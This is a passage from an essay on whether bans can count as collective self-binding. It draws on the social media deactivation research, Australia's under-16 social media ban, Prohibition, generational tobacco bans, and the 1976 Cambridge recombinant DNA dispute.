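The researchers also asked whether people would prefer a world with or without the platform. Only 33 percent of TikTok users preferred a world without it, although 60 percent had chosen the campus shutdown. For Instagram, 57 percent preferred a world without it, while 46 percent chose the shutdown. The discrepancy is not a misprint, since the 2024 version of the article gives the same four figures as the brief, which cites the version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025.

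Answers to the two questions are strongly correlated, but the questions measure different things. At least 27 percent of TikTok users chose a month without the app on campus but did not prefer a world without it. They may like the idea of a break that everyone takes together. At least 11 percent of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram but turned down the shutdown, perhaps because it would have cut them off from friends elsewhere. Participants estimated that only 60 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

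The Maps results suggest that when the question has money attached, some people choose to have everyone give up a product they don't want gone. The article's figures imply that about a quarter of Maps users chose to have everyone on campus give up the apps, while only 5 percent of respondents preferred a world without them. A similar gap would explain most of the disagreement over TikTok, but it would increase the disagreement over Instagram.

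Neither question is ideal for judging a ban, because people's answers to the direct question about abolition have no consequences for them, and the question that does have consequences covers one campus for one month. Anyone who cites the 60 percent as support for abolishing TikTok has to explain why only 33 percent of the same users said they wanted that.

### What the students' answers can't settle

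Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Some refused because they didn't want to be without an account while their friends still had one, so the sample probably leaves out many people who value the platforms highly. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent still said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed to take part. Weighting the two groups by size puts the share among all the Instagram users at about 47 percent. The participants were also young and mostly female, and they answered during the summer holidays.

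The campus shutdown never took place. The company that recruited the students had signed up an average of 7 percent of undergraduates at their universities, far short of the required two-thirds. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that target at 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely were no keener on keeping the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have come close to deception. All the values are predictions about a month that nobody experienced, and students might have missed the platform more or less than they expected.

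A month is also too short to show where people would go next. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, run while a US ban on TikTok seemed possible. The value people placed on other social apps rose more when everyone would lose TikTok than when only they would leave it. So if a government closes one platform, its users may move to another together and feel the same pressure there.

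In the experiment, the researchers would have compensated everyone who lost their account because of another student's decision. A real ban takes the platform away from people who value it without compensating them. Those people made up 40 percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Instagram users in this sample.

Partly for this reason, Bursztyn and colleagues' brief doubts that broad restrictions on adults make sense. Older adults may worry less about missing out and use social media more for information. The economists favour regulating features that make life worse for people without an account, such as hiding comments from them. They also suggest that groups could agree to take breaks together. Some of them founded Nomo, a company that promotes such breaks, so they have a commercial interest in that proposal. For children, Bursztyn and colleagues see the trap as another reason for age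 limits, alongside addiction and poor mental health.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has required a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts since 10 December 2025. Ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger users from having accounts. According to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*, children and parents face no penalties, and an independent review must begin within two years of the law taking effect. Under-16s may still view anything a platform shows without a login.

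A rule for a whole age group is a joint decision that could free people from a trap, but the government mainly defends the law as protection from harm. Biometric Update's *Australia's High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law* lists the risks that the government's lawyers named in court: addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, and worsened disordered eating and ADHD symptoms. If these risks are serious enough, they can justify the law even if most teenagers would rather keep their accounts.

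Parents supported the law and technology companies opposed it when it took effect, according to HeadTopics' *Reddit challenges Australia teen social media ban in High Court*. Parents may also allow accounts they would rather refuse. A mother who refuses her son an account cuts him off from classmates whose parents said yes, and she may give in for that reason alone. A common age limit would spare her the choice. Her support for the law is evidence of what she wants, but her son may want something else.

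It would be hard to describe the ban as experts imposing their judgement on the public. An elected parliament passed it in 2024, and Reddit's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, told the High Court that the online safety commissioner at the time had warned that a ban would be a blunt approach. He also said that the government introduced and passed the bill within a week and gave people 24 hours to comment, according to UA.News' *Reddit challenges Australia's under-16 social media ban in court*. Reddit opposes the law, but if its lawyer's account is accurate, parliament had very little time to hear from anyone the law would affect, including children.

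### The first year

By early March 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about five million accounts. This is not a count of children, because many people have several accounts and some may have opened new ones, according to Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*.

Surveys show a much smaller change. The regulator, eSafety, is following a group of families for two years. Its first report, *Early days, early insights*, compares answers from November and December 2025 with those from March and April 2026. The initial survey covered 4,121 children and their parents. The follow-up covered 1,021 families, and the main analysis includes 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*.

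The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that the share of children with an account fell from 52 to 42 percent after the ban. But the share using at least one of the restricted platforms fell only from about 86 to about 81 percent, and daily use barely changed, according to enikos.gr's *Αυστραλία*, a Greek news report on the study. On these figures, at least a third of the children were already using a platform without an account of their own before the ban, so a rule about accounts does little to restrict them.

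In a separate eSafety survey, nearly 70 percent of parents whose children had accounts before the ban said their children still had one on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok. *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports this figure. It also says that some platforms invited users who had already given an age under 16 to "correct" it through a further check, and that some users got back in that way. In June, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a study in which 85 percent of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media six months after the ban began.

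Much of this took the children little effort. About half of those who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age. Others had accounts that listed them as 16 or over, or passed a check that wrongly judged them old enough. In response, the government doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million and said it was preparing to sue some of the largest platforms.

There is little sign so far that children are better or worse off. More than 65 percent of those in the eSafety study said the ban had not affected their lives. They reported no real change in the time they spent with friends and family or on sport, music and the arts, but they used messaging and gaming services more. Jahangir and Scott report that complaints from under-16s about cyberbullying and image-based abuse had not clearly fallen after three months. The eSafety study has no comparison group of similar children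 not under a ban, so its results could easily hide a small effect or reflect changes the ban didn't cause.

These results don't show what would happen if most teenagers left. If teenagers stay on the platforms because others do, much of the benefit should appear only once a large share of a child's friends have left. With four in five still on the platforms, the few who were removed may be in the worst position, like the student who is the only one to leave TikTok (−79). A weakly enforced ban could therefore be worse for the children who comply than a well-enforced ban or no ban.

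The figures also don't show that teenagers reject the ban, since those who keep their accounts while their friends keep theirs may still want everyone to leave. Researchers could ask Australian teenagers the questions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students, but the American students' answers don't establish what Australian teenagers want.

### Restricting people who have no vote

On 3 and 4 November 2026, Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law, from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a group led by a Libertarian member of a state parliament. Both challengers argue that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Herzfeld called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", quoted in AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

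The government conceded that the ban limits teenagers' political communication, but called the limit minor and said the dangers justified it. The government's lawyers listed alternatives for teenagers, including reading without logging in, using messaging services and going through a parent's account (HeadTopics, *Commonwealth defends teen social media ban in High Court against Reddit challenge*). Reddit replied that the government could ban the harmful features instead of the accounts. Reddit also proposed a prompt to log off after an hour, which the government rejected as less effective.

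According to HeadTopics' *High Court hears Reddit and Digital Freedom Project challenge*, the judges questioned whether under-16s were politically engaged enough for the ban to have much effect. Justice James Edelman pointed out that young people had influenced political debate for centuries before social media existed. The court's ruling will be final, but it will decide only whether the law is constitutional, and a constitutional law can still override the wishes of the people it restricts.

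Reddit argued in its written submissions that the loss is especially serious for a group that "does not have the avenue of the ballot box". HeadTopics' *Reddit and Digital Freedom Project Challenge Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban* reports that two teenage plaintiffs withdrew in July, apparently because of concern about legal costs. That left the case to Reddit, which has a commercial interest, and the Digital Freedom Project, which is led by adults.

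Children's lack of a vote doesn't alone make the law illegitimate. If legislatures couldn't restrict people who can't vote, they couldn't protect children from anything the children wanted to do. Children can't vote on compulsory schooling either, and iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the age limit to minimum drinking ages.

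But a vote gives politicians a reason to care about the burden a law places on the people it restricts. When those people can't vote, politicians need another way to learn about that burden, and a 24-hour comment period is a poor way to do it. The eSafety study at least surveys thousands of children about their lives, but parliament had already passed the law, so the findings could not inform it. Adults who set a drinking age have usually lived under one, whereas hardly any of the adults who supported this ban had to spend their teenage years without an account while their friends had one, so they may underestimate what teenagers lose.

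Two features of the law make children's lack of a vote less serious. The restriction is temporary, since a 13-year-old has to wait three years for an account. Parliament can also repeal the law by an ordinary vote, so people who grow up under it can campaign against it as adults. But voting later can't restore the time with friends that some teenagers may lose while they wait.

Many of these children may not have settled views yet, so it is harder to say what they would want on reflection. Researchers could ask them at 18, when they can compare their experience with that of older siblings. Their approval would be some evidence in the ban's favor, but people often come to like whatever arrangement they grew up with, as Sunstein's health plan example suggests.

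Parents also disagree about what is good for their children. One may think a 15-year-old's account causes anxiety, while another sees it as the main way a child in a remote town keeps in touch with friends. The law favours the more cautious parents, but the others keep some freedom because they aren't punished and their children can use a parent's account. Parliament could instead have let platforms accept under-16s with a parent's permission. That would better accommodate parents who disagree, but it would also bring back the pressure on those who say no when others say yes.

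None of this carries over easily to adults. People generally accept that parents and governments may restrict a child for the child's own good, within limits, because children are still learning to judge risks. The government's lawyers relied on this reasoning when they told the court that children's brains are not fully developed. A government that banned adults from a platform for their own good would have to explain why its judgement should replace theirs. The government could argue that users are trapped and want a rule that applies to everyone, but adults can vote and answer for themselves, so it would need evidence that they want one. Even among the students, most TikTok users did not say they would prefer a world without it.

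## Prohibition, smoking bans and whether a society can bind itself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs, until the ship has passed. When the crew keep him tied despite his begging, they are following his orders rather than substituting their judgement for his.

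Supporters of a ban can describe it in the same way, as a law the public passes while it is thinking clearly to restrain itself when temptation comes. If they are right, the argument from substituted judgement fails, because the people restrained chose the restraint themselves. One person can certainly precommit, as the users who set limits on their own phones did, but it is less clear that millions of people who disagree with one another can.

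### From Ulysses to a constitution

The philosopher Jon Elster made the comparison well known in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a book mainly about individuals. He suggested in passing that regular elections might be "the electorate's method of binding itself and of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness", as Rothwell (2025) recounts in *Ulysses Rebound*. Spinoza, whom Elster (2000) quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, had already compared Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. The economist Friedrich Hayek had likened a constitution to a sober man restraining his later, drunken self.

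In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the legal scholar Stephen Holmes asks how a government that rests on consent can let a convention held two centuries ago pre-empt the consent of everyone since. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), by the philosopher János Kis, sets out Holmes's answer. A collection of individuals can't decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding, and it will decide very little if the losers can reopen the procedure each time. A constitution that makes the procedure hard to change therefore gives later generations a power they would otherwise lack. The argument doesn't depend on people being weak-willed, because perfectly rational people would need a settled procedure too.

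Holmes's argument supports constitutional rules that set a procedure, such as the length of a senator's term, but not those that rule out a particular act, such as a ban on liquor. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose criticism Kis also reports, replied that choosing a procedure is not really precommitment, because a rule for counting votes leaves open what people will vote for, whereas Ulysses ruled out one particular act.

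Holmes later gave up the comparison with Ulysses. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, points out that Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he ordered them to tie him to the mast. A scattered population with no agreed way of deciding has nobody who could give such an order.

### Disagreement, judgement and binding other people

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, made two further objections, which Kis examines at length. The first is that citizens keep disagreeing in good faith. Ulysses can look back on his begging and disown it, but when one majority passes a law and a later one wants to repeal it, often all that has changed is how many people hold each view. There is no reason to assume that the earlier majority expressed what the people really want and that the later one is not thinking clearly. The second objection concerns public panics.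 These are short, and Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would deal with them while leaving the final decision to the majority. The short waits in the phone experiment worked the same way.

His other objection is that a majority that binds itself with a constitution replaces its own judgement with that of a few judges. The crew's order was so exact that they had nothing to decide, but judges have to interpret a constitution's abstract principles before they can apply them to a disputed law.

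Kis accepts that politics differs from the ship in both respects, but he thinks a community can still bind itself. The ropes were justified because Ulysses decided better before the song than during it. One decision procedure can likewise be more reliable than another even when everybody is calm. In a referendum among millions, a single vote almost never changes the result, so most voters have little reason to study a complicated question. Members of a parliament have a real chance of affecting the outcome, and studying such questions is their job. So citizens who disagree about every particular law may still have good reason to leave the laws to a parliament.

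Kis argues that people can let someone else judge for them and still govern themselves, as long as they can correct the result afterwards. Voters can remove their representatives, and representatives can overrule judges by amending the constitution. He thinks amendment should be difficult, but possible for a broad and lasting coalition.

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, raises a different objection to Waldron's position, arguing that if reasonable disagreement were enough to disqualify a binding principle, it would also disqualify majority rule, because people can reasonably disagree about that too. Waldron must therefore accept that some principle can bind people who dispute it. Estlund adds that this alone doesn't show that courts should have the last word.

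Kis's reply seems right about procedures, but it does little to support writing a particular policy into a constitution. He wants the better-placed body to remain free to judge, and an amendment banning a product takes the decision away from both representatives and judges.

Elster's own change of mind weakens the case for restraint more. By 2000 he had concluded that constitutions may bind other people rather than their makers, and may not be able to bind anyone. He credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people try only to bind others. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2006), Elster adds that a parliament writing rules for future parliaments binds "itself" in a loose sense, whereas a convention that writes a constitution and then disbands no longer exists to be bound.

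Suppose 100 people vote on closing the bars. Forty of them never drink, and they all vote yes. Of the 60 drinkers, 20 want help with their drinking and vote yes, and the other 40 vote no. The ban passes by 60 to 40, and supporters can fairly call it the will of the majority. But two-thirds of the drinkers, the only people who have to give anything up, voted against it. The ban resembles the ropes only for the 20 drinkers who voted to restrain themselves.

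Most restraints are ordinary laws, which the next parliament can repeal. Waldron's worry about judgement hardly applies to them, because a later majority can still decide. His point about disagreement still counts against calling such a law the decision of a clear-headed public, but it no longer shows that the law wrongs a later majority. Elster's concession applies in full, because even an easily repealed law can bind people who never wanted it.

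An ordinary law also doesn't precommit the parliament that passes it, but it can precommit individuals. A drinker who votes to close the bars can't reopen them by himself when he later wants a drink.

### How Americans adopted Prohibition

In December 1917 the US Congress proposed an amendment to the Constitution that would ban making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The 36th state, the last one needed, ratified it on 16 January 1919, and the ban took effect a year later. The amendment did not make it illegal to buy or drink alcohol, so people who could afford it stocked their cellars with alcohol before the ban began.

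State legislatures ratified the Eighteenth Amendment without a national vote, and many women could not vote for those legislatures until the Nineteenth Amendment in August 1920. Ohio's voters rejected their legislature's ratification in a November 1919 referendum, by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hawke v. Smith* (1920) that the Constitution leaves ratification to legislatures, so Ohio's ratification stood.

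Prohibition still grew out of a popular movement, not the project of a few experts. Churches, women's organisations and the Anti-Saloon League had campaigned for decades, and about half the states had already banned liquor, several of them by popular vote. The war with Germany helped at the end by making grain scarce and turning people against brewers with German names.

Many of Prohibition's most committed supporters didn't drink, so they had no need to bind themselves. Some wanted to protect the wives and children of men who spent their wages on alcohol or came home violent, which is a reason to restrict drinking but isn't precommitment. The burden fell mainly on people who liked to drink, including many immigrants in the cities, where opposition was strongest.

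The amendment was also very hard to undo, because repeal needed another amendment, which any 13 of the 48 states could block. In 1920 the 13 smallest states had about 5 percent of the population. Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored Prohibition, said in 1930 that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

### How much people drank, and why the ban ended

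Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) using deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They concluded that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed back to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. It barely changed immediately after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to about where it had started.

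These estimates are rough because arrests depend on policing as well as drinking, and cirrhosis takes years to develop. Drinking had also begun to fall before 1920 because of state bans and wartime limits, so the amendment did not cause the whole decline. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2004), by Angela Dills and Miron, used state-level data to estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10 to 20 percent.

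Drinking stayed flat for a period after repeal in 1933. If the law had still been holding back a great deal of drinking, legal bars should have brought a sudden rise. The Depression may have prevented this by leaving people with less to spend. Some habits may also have faded, as the model in the phone experiment would predict.

Congress proposed repeal on 20 February 1933. It sent the question to specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures, the only time it has done so for an amendment. Most candidates had declared how they would vote, so the elections worked almost like a referendum, and nearly three-quarters of the votes went to repeal. On 5 December 1933, Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify.

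One interpretation is that Prohibition never expressed a considered preference. The best evidence is that many people didn't know what the amendment would ban. It left "intoxicating" undefined, and some supporters expected beer and light wine to stay legal. In the Volstead Act of October 1919, Congress then set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol, which ruled out both. In 1922 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled Americans by post. About 39 percent of respondents wanted the law enforced as it stood, 41 percent wanted beer and light wine allowed, and 21 percent wanted repeal. The respondents were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that the amendment had left out the option most voters could have accepted.

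However, entrenchment doesn't explain why that option took so long to arrive. The 0.5 percent limit was in an ordinary statute, so Congress could have loosened it by a simple majority at any time. It didn't loosen the limit for beer until March 1933. In 1928 voters elected another Congress with a large majority for Prohibition, and a president, Herbert Hoover, who supported it. Voters weigh many issues in an election, and Congress had failed to redistribute House seats after the 1920 census, which left the growing cities underrepresented. Even so, voters passed up several chances over ten years to elect people who would weaken the ban.

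The two-thirds rule clearly made a difference once. In December 1932 the House voted 272 to 144 for repeal, six votes short of two-thirds, and Congress passed it 11 weeks later. The difficulty of repeal may have mattered more before that, by persuading opponents of Prohibition that trying was pointless.

The other interpretation is that people had considered the matter in 1919 and later learned more. John D. Rockefeller Jr. was a lifelong teetotaller whose family had given money to the Anti-Saloon League. In June 1932 he publicly supported repeal because he thought drinking had increased, speakeasies had replaced saloons and respect for the law had collapsed. Pauline Sabin, who founded a women's organisation for repeal in 1929, had also welcomed Prohibition at first. Both still thought people should drink less, but they no longer believed this law would bring that about. The Depression gave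 others new reasons to support repeal, since governments needed the tax on alcohol and workers needed the jobs.

Repeal alone can't settle which interpretation is right because, as Waldron would say, the majority of 1933 wasn't necessarily the clear-headed one. The rest of the record partly supports both interpretations. Support for closing the saloons lasted for decades and won many votes, so it was probably considered. A ban on beer probably never had such wide support, and experience then turned some of the law's own backers against it. The repeal amendment let each state keep a ban, and Mississippi did so until 1966. In the passage that Elster quotes, Spinoza notes that Ulysses later thanked his crew for keeping him bound, whereas most Americans who voted in 1933 chose to end Prohibition.

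### What smokers say, and what they will pay for

No one polled drinkers in 1919, but researchers have often asked smokers whether they regret smoking. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues, reports a telephone survey from late 2002 of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. In each country about 90 percent agreed that if they had their lives over again they would not have started smoking. In the British government's press release *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), the head of Cancer Research UK put the figure at three-quarters, though she did not name a survey.

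Regretting the first cigarette is different from wanting to stop now, and both are different from wanting somebody else to make you stop. A smoker may wish he had never started and still prefer to carry on, because quitting would mean weeks of withdrawal. Some may also say they regret starting mainly because doctors and relatives have told them for years that they should.

A better test is whether smokers will risk their own money on quitting. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran this test in the Philippines and describe it in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered smokers a savings account to pay into for six months, followed by a urine test for nicotine. Smokers who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity.

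Eleven percent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. The economists chose at random who would receive it, so they could compare everyone who did with those who did not. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months, and the difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by 3 / 0.11, or about 27 percentage points.

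So the contract worked well for a small group. The 89 percent who refused did not all want to keep smoking. Some may have had no money to spare or thought they could manage without a contract, and others may have expected to fail. The terms also matter a great deal. In a later American trial, which Scott Halpern and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, 90 percent of participants accepted when they were offered a reward for quitting, but only 14 percent accepted when they had to put down a deposit that they would lose if they failed.

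A cigarette tax penalizes all smokers, whether they want it or not. Leaving aside what the government does with the money, a higher price can only hurt someone who already smokes as much as they want, but it might help someone who wants to smoke less. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tried to find out which effect is larger by matching changes in tobacco taxes with surveys of people's happiness in the United States and Canada. Because a tax changes who smokes, they used characteristics such as age and education to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, instead of comparing smokers with non-smokers. In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to everyone else after taxes rose.

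Defenders of restraint need this kind of evidence, but the finding has not been replicated everywhere. In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (2015), Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer used a similar method on data from 40 European countries and regions and found that higher prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives. Bans on smoking in public places had hardly any effect on average, although smokers who wanted to quit became more satisfied. Both studies report averages, and a tax that makes the average smoker happier can still make a contented smoker worse off.

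The argument that restrictions are a form of self-binding is therefore stronger for tobacco than it was for alcohol. It supports helping smokers quit, and perhaps taxes and smoke-free pubs, but very little of this evidence suggests that adult smokers want shops to stop selling cigarettes.

### Bans by year of birth

New Zealand and the United Kingdom both passed laws that forbid shops to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they are. The laws do not affect today's adult smokers, but the minimum age for buying tobacco rises by a year every year until no legal customers are left.

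New Zealand's parliament passed its law in December 2022. Besides banning sales by year of birth, the law reduced the number of shops that could sell tobacco and the amount of nicotine allowed in it, as the law firm Buddle Findlay explains in *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products (Smoked Tobacco) Amendment Act*. A new government took office after the October 2023 election and repealed all three measures as part of its plan for its first 100 days. Parliament passed the repeal under urgency, a procedure that lets it skip the usual public hearings, according to *Government implements its commitment to reverse regulation of smoked tobacco products* by the law firm Russell McVeagh. The repealing Act (legislation.govt.nz, 2024) received assent on 5 March 2024 and came into force the next day, before the ban by year of birth had prevented any sales.

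The repeal shows how little an ordinary law binds a parliament. It doesn't show what young New Zealanders wanted, because the 2023 election was not a vote on tobacco alone. The policy may come back. In August 2026, ahead of that year's election, the Labour Party said it would restore the ban, as Health Coalition Aotearoa reports in *Election 2026* (2026).

Smoking has continued to fall without the ban. Tobacco Reporter's *New Zealand Daily Smoking Rate Falls to 5.9%* (2026) reports that the share of adults who smoke every day fell from 9.4 to 5.9 percent in five years, while the share who vape every day rose from 6.4 to 11.2 percent. The decline weakens the claim that only a ban can end smoking, although 13.9 percent of Māori adults still smoke daily. The figures don't show how well the ban would have worked, because it would have affected hardly any adults before 2027.

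The British ban became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*. On 1 December, the campaigning charity Action on Smoking and Health still expected it to begin on schedule on 1 January 2027 (*New year, new smokefree future*). The Act punishes shops that sell tobacco to people born after 2008, and adults who buy it for them, but it doesn't make it a crime for those people to smoke. Adults can still buy vapes.

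By most tests this was a democratic decision. The governing party had promised the ban in its manifesto, and the previous Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had supported it. LabourList's *Labour will be the Government that finally ended smoking* (2026), an article by an MP who campaigned for the law, cites a YouGov poll for ASH in which 68 percent of the public supported it.

But the adults in that poll were all born before 2009, so none of them had anything to give up. Nobody born after 2008 was old enough to vote for the parliament in 2024. A majority has put a lifelong restriction on younger people and exempted itself, which is almost exactly what Elster meant when he said that constitutions may bind others.

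The best defence of the law uses older smokers' regret to predict how younger people would feel if they took up smoking. Suppose that without a ban 10 in every 100 people born in 2009 would become smokers, which is close to the current rate among British adults, and that between 75 and 90 percent of them would come to regret it. A fully effective ban would then save about eight or nine people in every 100 from that regret. It would deprive one or two of a habit they would have been content with, and the other 90 would lose an option they were never going to use. The ban also takes away nothing that these young people could legally buy before, since shops already can't sell tobacco to under-18s.

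This is a reasonable bet, but it rests on a prediction and not on anyone's consent. Some people will get cigarettes anyway, from older friends or on the black market. The surveys also covered only current smokers, so they missed people who had smoked for a few years, enjoyed it and stopped without much trouble.

Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK and a smoker, has attacked the law because in ten years a 28-year-old will be able to buy cigarettes and a 27-year-old will not, Quinn reports in *Farage pledges to repeal 'idiotic' smoking ban if Reform wins next election*. The political theorist Johannes Kniess has answered this kind of objection, according to *Dospělost už nestačí*, an article on the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz. He argues that the law would be unfair discrimination only if it left the younger group simply worse off, and that they gain freedom from addiction in return for losing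 the freedom to buy cigarettes.

Kniess's answer depends on the same forecast, and it becomes less convincing as the group gets older. Unlike Australia's age limit for social media, which ends at 16, this ban lasts for life. In 2049 a woman born in 2009 will be 40, and shops will still have to refuse to sell her tobacco because of a forecast parliament made when she was at school.

But she will have had a vote for more than twenty years. Farage has promised to repeal the ban if his party wins, and the oldest people it covers will be able to vote in the next general election, due by 2029. Supporters of the law published an analysis, cited by LabourList, in which 60 percent of Reform voters favoured it. Pollsters could now survey people born in 2009 and 2010 as a separate group about the ban, then ask the same people again at 25, when they will know how many of their friends took up smoking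 anyway.

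## Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seven months later it allowed them, on the advice of a board of residents who did no such research. Unlike alcohol and tobacco, the technology had hardly any users outside laboratories yet, so the dispute was about who should decide. This makes the case a good test of the argument from substituted judgement.

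### What biologists could do and what they feared

By the early 1970s, biologists could use enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and join it to a carrier, such as a small ring of bacterial DNA. A bacterium that took up the carrier copied the foreign gene each time it divided. DNA had always recombined within species, but researchers could now move a chosen gene from one species into another. Supporters hoped for cheaper insulin, crops that make their own nitrogen fertiliser and a better understanding of cancer, according to *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

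Researchers usually inserted the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Critics feared that a strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus, or one for antibiotic resistance, might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli* after other biologists raised this danger. Nobody knew of such an organism harming anyone, but the work was too new for this to be strong evidence of safety.

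In 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to end the pause and to match safeguards to the estimated danger of each experiment. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a history of the debate, Leber (2025) counts 155 participants. Most were molecular biologists, 16 were journalists, three were lawyers and one was a medical ethicist.

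The organisers hoped to keep the question of risk among scientists. Botelho (2019) recalls in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars have long criticised the conference for being insular. The participants treated the issue as one of laboratory safety, and so also set aside whether anyone should be moving genes between species at all, and for what purposes. Some scientists felt the difficulty, including the molecular biologist David Baltimore, who said in a talk at MIT before the conference, "We're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest."

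Experts therefore began the 1974 pause and decided when it should end, and nobody asked the public about either decision.

### The council's halt

In the spring of 1976, Harvard planned to turn two rooms into a laboratory for riskier genetic engineering experiments, with $500,000 from the National Institutes of Health. Some of its own biologists objected, notably Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Until then, only the university's scientists and administrators had taken part in the decision, as The Harvard Crimson's *The Inevitability of Discovery* pointed out that summer. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had already quarrelled with Harvard over its tax privileges, learned of the plan from a local weekly, spoke to Hubbard and Wald, and proposed a public hearing.

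The council held the first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its safety guidelines. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory, the kind Harvard wanted, had controlled access and low air pressure so that air would flow in rather than out. P4 added airlocks, showers and treatment of the air and waste.

Protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. According to a retrospective in the local news site Cambridge Day (2026), questioners asked whether there was zero risk and scientists answered in probabilities, which did little to reassure the audience.

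At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. The margin appears in *Current Opinion* (1976) by Science for the People, a group of radical scientists and activists who wanted a much wider moratorium. They complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides and that the halt covered only P3 and P4 experiments. Leber describes a halt on all recombinant work, but the activists' account is more likely to be right, since they were writing at the time and objected to the halt's narrow scope.

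In the autumn the council unanimously extended the halt by three months. Strike reports in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that the review board had already agreed on the extension with the university scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who favoured the research, did not object to giving the board a reasonable amount of time.

The halt also affected Harvard very little, because its new laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. MIT had some P3 laboratories that it could have used sooner. A pause is easier to accept when it causes little delay, so the case is weak evidence of how scientists or the public would have reacted to a long and expensive one.

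### How residents judged a dispute among experts

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He explained to the council why he had rejected two other designs (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have spent its time on the two camps trying to win over the neutrals. A board of scientists would have been hard to fill, he said, because the dispute had begun among scientists and few who understood the subject were neutral. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore asked residents from different occupations and neighbourhoods to serve.

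Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, gives the full list:

- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- John Brusch, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
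- Mary Lucille Banach, a nun on the staff of a hospital board
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a policy programme at Tufts University

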